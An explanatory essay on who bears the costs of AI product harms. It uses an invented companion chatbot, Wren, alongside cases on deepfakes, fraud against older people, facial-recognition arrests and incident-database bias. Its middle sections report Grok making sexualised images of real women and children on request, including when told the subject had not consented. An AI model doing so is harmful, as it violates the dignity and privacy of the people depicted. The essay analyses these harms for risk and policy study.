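# Who bears the costs of AI product harms, and how affected groups are represented in company safety decisions

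## Basic terms and the three roles in a product decision

AI products such as chatbots and image generators can harm their users, people whom users target, and people with no connection to the product. Companies make most of the choices about safeguards, and the people harmed when a safeguard fails have usually had no part in those choices. The questions of who bears these losses, and who represents those people while the company is still deciding, span economics, law, the ethics of risk, and the theory of political representation.

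Fernway, an invented company, runs a general-purpose chatbot and is deciding whether to add a companion, a character named Wren that stores notes on earlier conversations and writes like a close friend. Users could upload a photograph to give Wren a face. Fernway's product team expects many adults to enjoy the feature and subscriptions to rise. It also expects that some thirteen-year-olds will use the feature and lie about their age, and that someone will upload a photograph of a former girlfriend and request sexual images. A distressed user may finish a long night of talking with Wren more convinced that a neighbour is plotting against him.

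Anyone Wren can harm belongs to an affected group, whether or not they use it. The former girlfriend and the neighbour are affected non-users because someone else's use harms them. Fernway faces a product safety decision, which is a company's choice about what a product may do, for whom, with which safeguards, and when to launch, change or withdraw it. A safeguard is a feature or rule meant to reduce harm, such as an age check, a refusal or an alert to a parent.

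Judging a decision like this one starts with listing who could be harmed and measuring how the harm falls across groups. The next step is to find out who is liable, what injured people have received, and who decides inside the company. After that, the task is to choose who speaks for the affected people, consult them, and weigh safeguards that burden some people to protect others.

### Harm, cost and externality

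The bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress define harm as a setback to interests, particularly in life, health and welfare, and risk as a possible future harm, according to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*.

Whether something is a setback depends on what it is compared with. On the counterfactual account, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg made famous, we compare what happened with what would have happened without the conduct in question. Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, calls this the dominant theory and defends it against bioethicists who think it badly flawed. A man who ends up isolated after talking to Wren for six months has suffered harm, on this account, only if he would have been less isolated without Wren, and he may have become isolated anyway. The former girlfriend's case looks simpler,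 since there would be no image without the photo feature. But Fernway's lawyers will point out that the user might have gone to another company's image generator.

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. *Name it to tame it*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), likewise reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm, directly or indirectly, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. If a Fernway reviewer catches a sexual image before it reaches the user, the event is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. Two tallies of AI incidents for the same year may therefore differ a good deal.

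A cost is the loss of money, time, health or reputation that a harm causes someone. Economists call it an externality when it falls on someone who did not choose the activity. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes such effects as reaching "people not directly involved in the transactions". Pollution is the standard example. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) explains that a polluter considers its own direct costs and profit, but not its neighbours' medical bills or the lost tourist trade. Because its private cost leaves these out, it is lower than the total cost of production, and the polluter produces too much. Similarly, Fernway's subscription price covers servers and salaries, but not the month the former girlfriend takes off work.

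Economists' two classic remedies are for the state to tax the activity by the amount of the harm, or for the parties to bargain. Helbling notes that bargaining needs well-defined rights, low transaction costs and equal information on both sides. None of these conditions holds for the former girlfriend, who does not know that anyone is uploading her photograph.

### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

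In 2007 the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed examining a risk through three roles: the people exposed to it, the people who benefit from it, and the people who decide on it. Hansson (2018) turned the idea into a procedure in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*. The analyst sorts everyone concerned into the roles, looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles, and then considers each person's balance of risk and benefit, how risks and benefits are distributed, people's rights, and the power among them. Hansson calls the roles "distinct but compatible", so one person can hold all three. He intends the procedure to supplement ordinary estimates of probability and severity.

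All three do meet in a forty-year-old who has read Fernway's warnings and subscribes because she enjoys the company. She decides to run the risk, she is exposed to it and she gets the benefit. If it goes badly she has suffered a loss, but nobody imposed the risk on her. (She had no hand in how Fernway built Wren, so this holds for her choice to subscribe and not for the design.)

The thirteen-year-old does not clearly hold all three roles. He is exposed, and he may well benefit from Wren. He also clicked the button, but few people would say that a thirteen-year-old's click makes the risk his own. Fernway decided when it chose a weak age check, and perhaps a parent did too, though the parent may not know that Wren exists. The former girlfriend and the neighbour are exposed but neither decide nor benefit. Fernway decides and benefits, and it is exposed mostly to bad press and liability, the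 legal duty to pay for harm one has caused or is held responsible for.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies the method in detail outside AI, to rollups, which are services that process cryptocurrency transactions in bulk away from the main Ethereum blockchain. Operators make the decisions and collect fees while users bear the largest losses, which Ishmaev and colleagues think encourages risk-taking. Users get lower fees but have no say in the decisions that put them at risk. Ishmaev and colleagues consider this a procedural flaw even where users clearly gain more than they risk. In 111 of the 129 projects they examined (86%), operators could change the underlying contracts immediately, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first. Few recorded incidents reflect this hazard, but Ishmaev and colleagues give it high priority because the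 possible loss is so large.

That ranking depends on a judgement about severity, which the roles alone don't provide. Assigning people to roles also takes judgement. The paper's table lists end users as beneficiaries, but its text places many of them among the people who are only exposed, on the grounds that a slightly cheaper transaction is a small benefit compared with the possible loss of their funds. The same reasoning could put the thirteen-year-old in the same role as the former girlfriend, depending on how much one thinks Wren helps him.

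Experts on AI risk see a similar pattern across the industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to AI risks, using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as most vulnerable, and suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data as least vulnerable. These ratings are opinions about exposure and sensitivity, not counts of injuries. The stakeholder category is also broader than affected non-users, because it includes consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, some of whom use the products themselves.

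Hermansson and Hansson attach seven questions to the three roles, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, go through one by one:

1. How far do the people exposed benefit from their exposure?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide on it?
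5. Do they have access to all the relevant information?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

Question 6 is the hardest for Fernway. In nuclear power, the obvious people who cannot be reached are future generations. With Wren, those people are alive now, but Fernway cannot know whose face the next user will upload. Question 3 is difficult because an offer of money for accepting a risk can look like a bribe. On question 7, Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand warn that decision-makers who gain from others' exposure may lose their credibility. The questions help locate a problem but do not resolve it, because the answer to question 2 depends on which moral theory one holds.

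### Why a larger total does not settle the matter

Suppose Wren is worth $20 a year to each of a million adult subscribers, and that a hundred people a year are depicted in sexual images, with each suffering a loss equivalent to $50,000. The gains come to $20 million and the losses to $5 million. Fernway's finance team reports a net benefit of $15 million and recommends the launch.

Conventional risk analysis would lead to the same conclusion. It uses what Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, calls collectivist weighing, in which an option passes if the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total risks. Medical research ethics has a much stricter standard, under which the benefits to each individual must outweigh the risks to that same individual. Wren fails this standard because a woman who never uses the product gains nothing from it, so any added risk to her is too much.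 Hermansson (2005) objects that the collectivist test cannot protect the individual from unfair exposure.

The sum also does not reflect how concentrated a risk is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone who minimises expected deaths must therefore expose the one person, which many reasonable people would refuse to do.

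Defenders of weighing total risks against total benefits reply that the individual standard, applied strictly, would forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. It would also let one exposed person deprive a million others of something they value. Critics can't simply cite medicine as a precedent either, because in Hansson's 2004 article the difference between fields seems to come from habits of thought and social relations, not from any explicit justification.

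Hansson's proposal falls between the two. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of "an equitable system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage (quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*). Drivers meet this condition fairly well, since each endangers the others and each gets to drive. There is no comparable exchange between the man with the photograph and the woman in it. Fernway might answer that she benefits from other AI products. As far as I can tell from the proposal, its weak point is how broadly one may define the system, because a broad enough system would excuse almost any exposure. At a minimum, Fernway should be able to name the advantage she gets.

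### Being harmed, paying, being protected and having a say

A cost bearer is anyone left with a loss after any compensation, insurance or public support, so a harm can have cost bearers other than the person who suffers it. In this case, the former girlfriend suffers the harm. If her therapy and lost wages come to $9,000, and her insurer pays $5,000 and Fernway pays $1,000 in a settlement, then all three are cost bearers. She bears the remaining $3,000, as well as the distress.

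Fernway then programs Wren to refuse such requests. This protects other women in the future but doesn't help this woman, whose pictures are already circulating. If Fernway also invites her to tell the product team what happened, she gains some say but doesn't recover the $3,000 or her privacy. An effective age check, by contrast, might protect the thirteen-year-old without anyone asking his opinion. If a journalist asks who paid for the therapy and a company responds by describing its advisory council, it hasn't answered the question.

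People can have more or less say in a decision. Consultation means asking for their views while keeping the power to decide. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) publishes a spectrum with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Consulting means obtaining feedback from the public, and the public makes the final decision only at the empower level.

Representation means that someone acts for a group in a decision and has some basis for claiming to do so. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's shortest definition of "represent" is to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes two formal aspects of representation. Authorisation is how the representative gained the position, and accountability is how the represented can punish a representative who ignores them or get a response from one.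 The entry also distinguishes delegates, who follow the expressed wishes of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgement of what is best. Elections are the familiar basis for claiming to represent people, but campaign groups and other unelected bodies also speak for people, and theorists disagree about who is entitled to do so.

Fernway consults parents when it interviews forty of them about Wren. If it gives a children's charity a seat on the committee that approves the launch, children have a representative, provided the charity has some basis for claiming to speak for them. A charity that has never spoken to a thirteen-year-old about companion chatbots acts as a trustee at best. If the committee can only advise, Fernway still makes the decision.

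### The decisions a company makes

Wren looks like one decision, to launch or not. In practice Fernway has at least five kinds to make, and they reach different people.

- Behaviour rules for the model fix what Wren may write or draw and when it must refuse. They cover whether Wren may declare love for a user, and what it writes when a user mentions suicide or a plotting neighbour.
- Age limits consist of a minimum age and a way of checking it. A typed-in birthday costs nothing and lets the thirteen-year-old through; an identity check stops more children and obliges every adult to hand over a document.
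- Feature launches can go ahead piece by piece. Fernway could release Wren without the photo upload, which would remove this route to the former girlfriend and leave subscribers with the conversation they came for.
- Usage policies tell users what they may do with the product. A ban on sexual images of real people belongs here, but without a matching behaviour rule in the model it works only when somebody catches the user.
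- Withdrawal of a model means switching off or replacing the system behind Wren. It can end a harm quickly. It also takes the character away from people who have grown attached to it, and if Fernway does it overnight they have no more time to prepare than the rollup users had to move their money.

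## Listing who can be harmed, including people who never used the product

Fernway records its subscribers' countries, the ages they gave, and how many hours they spend talking, but it has no data on the former girlfriend. If the product team starts its list of affected groups from customer records, it will leave out her and everyone else who never opened an account.

It works better to start from the product and move outwards, asking what relation each person has to it. For Wren there are six:

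- Ordinary users, such as the forty-year-old who subscribes for the company.
- Users at raised risk. These include minors, people in a mental health crisis, and some isolated or older people.
- People whom users target, such as the former girlfriend.
- People about whom someone uses the output. If a user takes Wren's remarks about the plotting neighbour to the police, the neighbour joins this group.
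- Workers who label training data or review flagged conversations.
- The public, who can lose something they hold in common, such as a fair election, without anyone singling them out.

For each entry, the team then writes out who does what with the product, what it produces, where that output goes, and what the harmed person loses. The team can usually see from this sequence where a safeguard would interrupt the harm. If nobody can write the sequence, the entry may be only a vague worry.

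Harm taxonomies help with the final step, the loss. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues to define nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. One incident can fall under several. The former girlfriend's loss is at least psychological, reputational and financial. It is also a loss of autonomy, which here includes control over one's identity.

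The choice of taxonomy affects which harms a team can record. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their taxonomy with eight others, of which only three cover reputational harm and only three cover environmental harm. A team using one of the five that omit reputational harm would have no category for the harm done when the pictures reach the former girlfriend's employer. All of these taxonomies classify types of harm, so a team still needs the list of relations to identify the people affected.

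### Users, ordinary and at raised risk

People scrolling through Facebook or Instagram can lose money to scam adverts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes adverts in which an AI-made likeness of a public figure appears to have profited from an investment. A user who clicks lands on a fraudulent page and may enter payment details there. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not sufficiently assess this tactic and gave users poor tools for reporting adverts they had recognised as scams, though Meta can still reply.

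The victims here use Instagram but not the generator that made the advert. Whether they count as users depends on which product the list covers, so the list should name the product and the feature at the top.

The best-known harms to users at raised risk are suicides and delusions among people who had talked with chatbots at length. A less familiar case involves teenagers on the social network X, where anyone can prompt the chatbot Grok by tagging it under a post. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. A manual check found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, some very young. In most of the examples with teenagers, a girl posted a photo of herself and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of her as a ballerina. Male users then replied asking Grok to undress or degrade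 her, and Grok generated those images too.

An age check on sexual content would not have helped these girls, since they had not asked to see any.

### The Grok images

The same feature produced one of the largest known cases of harm to people whom users target. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photos of real women and children by removing clothes or adding bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it.

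It took little effort because the photo was often already on X, the request needed only a sentence, and Grok posted the result publicly. In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, for any purpose, came from someone other than the original poster.

Three groups estimated how much of the output was sexual. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
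|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in all |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | About 65% sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in all |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% with someone in minimal clothing |

The Center's figure is higher partly because the Center counted men and children as well as women, and included images of people in swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not look at the original photos or the prompts and did not determine consent. The 3 million therefore includes any woman who asked for a picture of herself in a bikini, so it is a poor count of non-consensual images, although it is often read as one.

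The figure for children needs similar care. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. With only 101 images in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the Center's definition of a sexualised image is not a legal one.

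Bouchaud found public figures in only 6% of the images. The women's median apparent age was about 22.5, as estimated by an AI model. Some victims could never have complained. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok edited an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January, to put her in a bikini. The list of people harmed should also include her family.

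X first restricted Grok on 8 January, limiting image creation on the network to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but the rule protected nobody from paying users. On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature again, so that Grok's X account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothes, for any user in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to stop Grok generating images of real people in bikinis wherever such images are illegal. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while its separate app and website let users make sexual images in private.

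In June, after these changes, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented.

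Within weeks, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Decisions have been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has been open since 12 January without a finding. In October, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts reach pornography. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that. The European Commission's inquiry was also undecided on 3 December, the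 week an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

### Fraud against older people

Fraudsters also use AI products. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counted AI-related complaints for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of these complaints (3,143) but accounted for 39% of the losses ($352 million). Their losses averaged about $112,000 a complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else, including people who gave no age.

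The best-known AI scam is a phone call in which a cloned voice imitates a grandchild in trouble. Victims of all ages lost just over $5 million to these "distress" scams, compared with $632 million to investment scams. According to the FBI, a typical investment scam begins with a text message, an advert or a dating profile and soon moves to a messaging app. The scammers use AI to carry on thousands of conversations that each look different, and to make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to endorse the scheme. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake platform, sees fake profits and sends more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then vanish. Scammers posing as a "recovery" firm later contact some victims.

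Writing out the sequence of events helps identify people whom a list of victims would miss. The celebrity has lost control over how their face and voice are used. The person typing may be a captive, since criminal groups in Southeast Asia use trafficked workers to run many of these operations.

The AI total is probably too low, because the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. But these scams existed before chatbots, so the total probably also includes some losses that would have happened without AI, which the FBI's figures don't separate out. Among people over 60, losses to all kinds of internet crime rose by 59% in 2025, to $7.7 billion, while complaints rose by 37%.

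### People about whom someone uses the output

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, never used the software that led to her arrest. In April and May 2025, someone with a fake US Army identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. According to A&E (2026), police in West Fargo put the photo from a card into Clearview AI, a search tool built on billions of pictures, many scraped from the internet, and it returned Lipps as a match. WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026), which relies on a fundraising page, reports that police searched with surveillance footage instead. By Lipps's account, a detective then looked at her driving licence and social media and confirmed that she was the suspect.

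US marshals arrested her at home on 14 July while she was looking after four young children. She says she had never been to Fargo. She spent four months in a Tennessee jail without bail and could not plead her case until officers took her to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody in total.

The detective's check added very little. The software had picked Lipps out of billions of pictures because she looked like the suspect, so a second look at her face was bound to find a resemblance. Asking where she had been on the days of the withdrawals would have tested something other than her looks.

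Fargo's police at first defended their safeguards. A week later, their chief apologised for mistakes in the investigation and announced new rules for facial recognition (MPR News, 2026). Within days, Reason published *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* names other people whom US police arrested after a facial recognition match. Michael Oliver, a Black man in Detroit, says he lost his job because of his arrest in 2019 (Fortune, 2023). Critics argue that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often than white people, which would make people of colour overrepresented among the non-users it harms.

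### Workers and the public

A company building a filter to recognise descriptions of abuse needs people to read and label examples. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had sent such text to a contractor, Sama, whose employees in Kenya read and labelled passages about child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for take-home pay of less than $2 an hour. All four employees Time interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama said counselling was available. Abercrombie and colleagues also say that large technology companies exploit gig workers who classify harmful content, but they mention this only to explain why they used volunteers for their own labelling.

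This harm came from building a safeguard. If Fernway trains Wren to refuse sexual images of real people, it may need workers to look at a great many of them. The decision that protects the former girlfriend would then add those workers to the list of people who can be harmed.

Harm to the public is the hardest to write as a sequence, because the last step often involves no particular person. Abercrombie and colleagues cite, for example, a robocall in New Hampshire that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. Voters who believed the message and stayed at home lost their vote, but everyone else in the state also had a less reliable election, including people who never picked up the phone. The paper also mentions communities near data centres, which can lose water and energy to systems their residents may not use.

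### Why harm concentrates on some groups

Four factors help explain why a product hurts some groups much more than others: how often people encounter the hazard (exposure), how much damage the same contact does to them (susceptibility), whether they can avoid it beforehand, and whether they can recover afterwards. Porcha Woodruff, for example, was more susceptible to harm in custody than most people because she was pregnant when Detroit police arrested her after a facial recognition match.

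Among the women in the Grok images, exposure was high for those who were young and had photos on X. Susceptibility varied, presumably with how a woman's family or employer would react to the pictures, but none of the three counts measured it. The other two factors were bad for nearly everyone. A woman could leave X, but an acquaintance could still put her photo into the Grok app. Recovery depends largely on finding the pictures. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 of them, including 46 women, appeared in sexual deepfakes or were associated with them. Eight had manipulated images online at the time, and the total of 50 also counts pages that link to a "nudifier" app beside a politician's biography. EU rules leave victims to find and report such material and set no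 fixed deadline for platforms to remove it, while new rules in the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours.

Older people's losses to AI-assisted fraud look different, because exposure does not obviously explain why they are so concentrated. People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints to the FBI's centre in 2025 but only 14% of the AI-related ones, although older victims may be worse at spotting AI. The gap is in the loss per complaint, which may have more to do with savings than gullibility, since a scammer can take $112,000 only from someone who has it or can borrow it. Avoiding the loss is at least possible, because the victim has to send the money, but recovery is poor. In 2025 only 642 cases with victims over 60, across all kinds of fraud, entered the FBI's process for freezing stolen funds. The FBI froze about half of the $65 million in those cases, in a year when the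 age group lost $7.7 billion. A retired person also has few working years left in which to earn the money back.

The two groups need different safeguards. A bank that delays a large transfer gives an older customer time to reconsider. The women had no similar chance to prevent the harm, so the product itself has to stop the image from being created.

### Where lists go wrong

The most common mistake is to list only customers. X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform, and rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Age checks can protect children who use the platform, but they do nothing for a young girl who has no account and whose photo someone else has posted.

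Another mistake is to list "older people" or "minors" without dividing the group further. In the FBI's figures for people over 60, losses averaged about $1,600 across 48,064 phishing complaints and about $208,000 across 16,926 investment complaints. A warning about suspicious links might help many people targeted by phishing but do nothing for someone who has been chatting with a friendly "adviser" for three months. Fernway's older subscribers will similarly divide into people who enjoy Wren and people who have nobody else to talk to.

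People who relate to a product in two ways are easy to overlook. Fernway's team could list the girl who asked for a ballerina picture as a minor and propose an age check, or list her as a target and propose that the model refuse to undress people. Both proposals are reasonable, but neither entry records that her own harmless request drew people who could use the same tool on the same photo. A setting that let only the author of a post summon the chatbot beneath it would have stopped them from doing this under her post, though a determined user could still copy the photo elsewhere. The team is much more likely to think of that setting if it lists her once, as both a user and a target.

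## Measuring how harm is spread across groups

Fernway's list of affected groups doesn't show how much of the harm each group suffers. Suppose its general-purpose chatbot has 10 million users and harms 10,000 of them in a year. The average rate is 0.1%, which a product team might well describe to its board as low. Now suppose that 2% of users are in a mental health crisis, and that they make up 8,000 of the 10,000 users harmed.

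| | Users | Harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 200,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 9,800,000 | 2,000 | about 0.02% |
| All users | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

People in crisis are almost 200 times as likely to suffer harm as everyone else. Their risk is 40 times the average, while the risk for everyone else is about one-fifth of the average.

Neither rate counts harmed people who don't use the product. If users also target 5,000 people who have no account, the total harm rises by half, but every number in the table stays the same. Adding a row for these people is awkward because Fernway would have to know how many people were at risk, and that group arguably includes anyone with a photograph online. A plain count or a rate per million images generated would be more useful.

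The table also assumes that Fernway can tell who belongs to the subgroup. If the subgroup were minors, with the same numbers, and half of them had entered an adult's date of birth, Fernway would record 100,000 minors, 4,000 of them harmed. The recorded rate would still be 4%, provided the children who lied were at the same risk as the others. But the other 4,000 harmed children would be counted as adults, tripling the recorded adult rate to 0.06%, and a safeguard that applies only to recorded minors could prevent at most half of the harm to minors.

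A small random sample will not find the problem either. Reviewers can expect one harmed person among 1,000 users picked at random, but about 80 among 2,000 people picked from the subgroup.

To fill in this table with real data, Fernway needs to know how many people were harmed, how many were exposed, and whether the product caused the harm. Incident records, usage data and experiments each provide part of this information.

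### Incident records

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used one of them, the AIAAIC repository, to see which groups appear most often. In March and April 2024, experts read incident descriptions and marked the type of harm and the people affected, producing 816 annotations.

Users and "vulnerable groups" appeared most often, while investors hardly appeared. Under human rights and civil liberties, vulnerable groups appeared in 40 annotations and users in 39. Under physical harm, vulnerable groups appeared in 22 and users in 14. Under loss of autonomy, users appeared most often, with 29 annotations, followed by artists and other content creators with 15.

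These numbers are small, and they count annotations rather than incidents. More than one expert could annotate the same incident, and some annotations concern potential harm. The numbers also don't account for the size of each group, so users may appear often simply because there are many of them. It is more striking that vulnerable groups appear about as often as users, since they are presumably fewer. But the two categories overlap (a thirteen-year-old using a chatbot fits both), so the counts can't be turned into rates.

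A much larger collection covers children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI was materially involved and at least one person affected was under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Two team members coded each incident independently, apart from a pilot batch, and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded a harm to the individual child, a wider harm to society, and the one failure most directly implicated in the harm (the "failure mode").

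Two examples show how the coding works. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, put ordinary photos of female classmates through a "nudification" app and shared the results. The coders recorded sexualisation as the harm and malicious use as the failure. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a loss of rights and freedoms as the harm and poor reliability as the failure. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded.

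Harms to dignity and identity were the most common, with 475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harms followed with 409, then loss of autonomy with 135 and physical harm with 85. In 112 cases the reports contained too little detail to assign any individual harm.

The failure modes fall into four families:

| Family | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
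| How people and organisations deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Faults in the model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms", such as Snapchat's chatbot discussing age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone cannot predict most of the documented ways in which children are harmed.

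That conclusion depends on the rule that coders assign only one failure to each incident. The Almendralejo case is coded as malicious use, but an app that refused to make nude images of schoolgirls would have prevented it. If the coders had counted every contributing failure, the share of incidents involving a model failure would probably be larger.

The coders also disagreed fairly often. In a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the team treats its findings on failure modes as provisional. The coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both failure modes in each pair belong to the same family, so the family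 totals are more reliable than the counts for single failure modes.

Jiao and colleagues also report that harm to an individual child is frequently linked to harm at the level of society. This finding deserves less weight because their coding scheme gives nearly every incident one code for individual harm and one for societal harm, which creates most of the link.

### Whose harms go unrecorded

Both studies can count only events that were recorded in a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event has to pass before it is recorded. Wren's possible victims could be missed at any of them.

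1. Detection: the harm must be detectable. The former girlfriend can't detect anything while the pictures stay in a private group chat.
2. Attribution: someone must recognise that AI played a part. The neighbour may know only that the police came to his door.
3. Recording: someone must create a record, and it must survive. A man who slowly stops seeing his friends leaves none.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record must reach a person who reports it. A confidential settlement ends here.
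5. Capture: the database must pick up the report, which is less likely if a local paper published it in a language the database covers badly.
6. Scope: the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

The biases multiply from one filter to the next. Suppose 80% of the harms to one group get through each filter, but only 40% of the harms to another group. After six filters, 26% of the first group's harms are in the database and 0.4% of the second's. A two-to-one disadvantage at each step has become 64 to one. (These percentages are invented, and few groups will be worse off at every step.)

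According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be recognised are sudden, dramatic, obviously connected with AI, and suffered by articulate English speakers with resources. The least likely are slow, diffuse harms to marginalised or remote people. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

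The same skew affects the figures on children. Jiao and colleagues point out that emotional dependence builds up in private and rarely produces an event that people can report. The incident record contains more cases of sexualisation than of emotional dependence, but sexualisation may not be more common among children.

Databases can also contain too many entries. The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically and processes them in four-day windows, so later coverage of the same death may become a separate incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a download of the monitor's American chatbot incidents for cases about suicide or self-harm, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases involving four people remained. Four is still a minimum, since it includes only people whose cases made the news.

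A rise in reported incidents is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Products may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested in covering them.

### What companies can count

A company can detect things in its own traffic that newspapers won't report. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress.

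| Signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. One person can appear in several rows, so adding the rows up would count some people more than once.

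To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. It says the results are initial and may change substantially.

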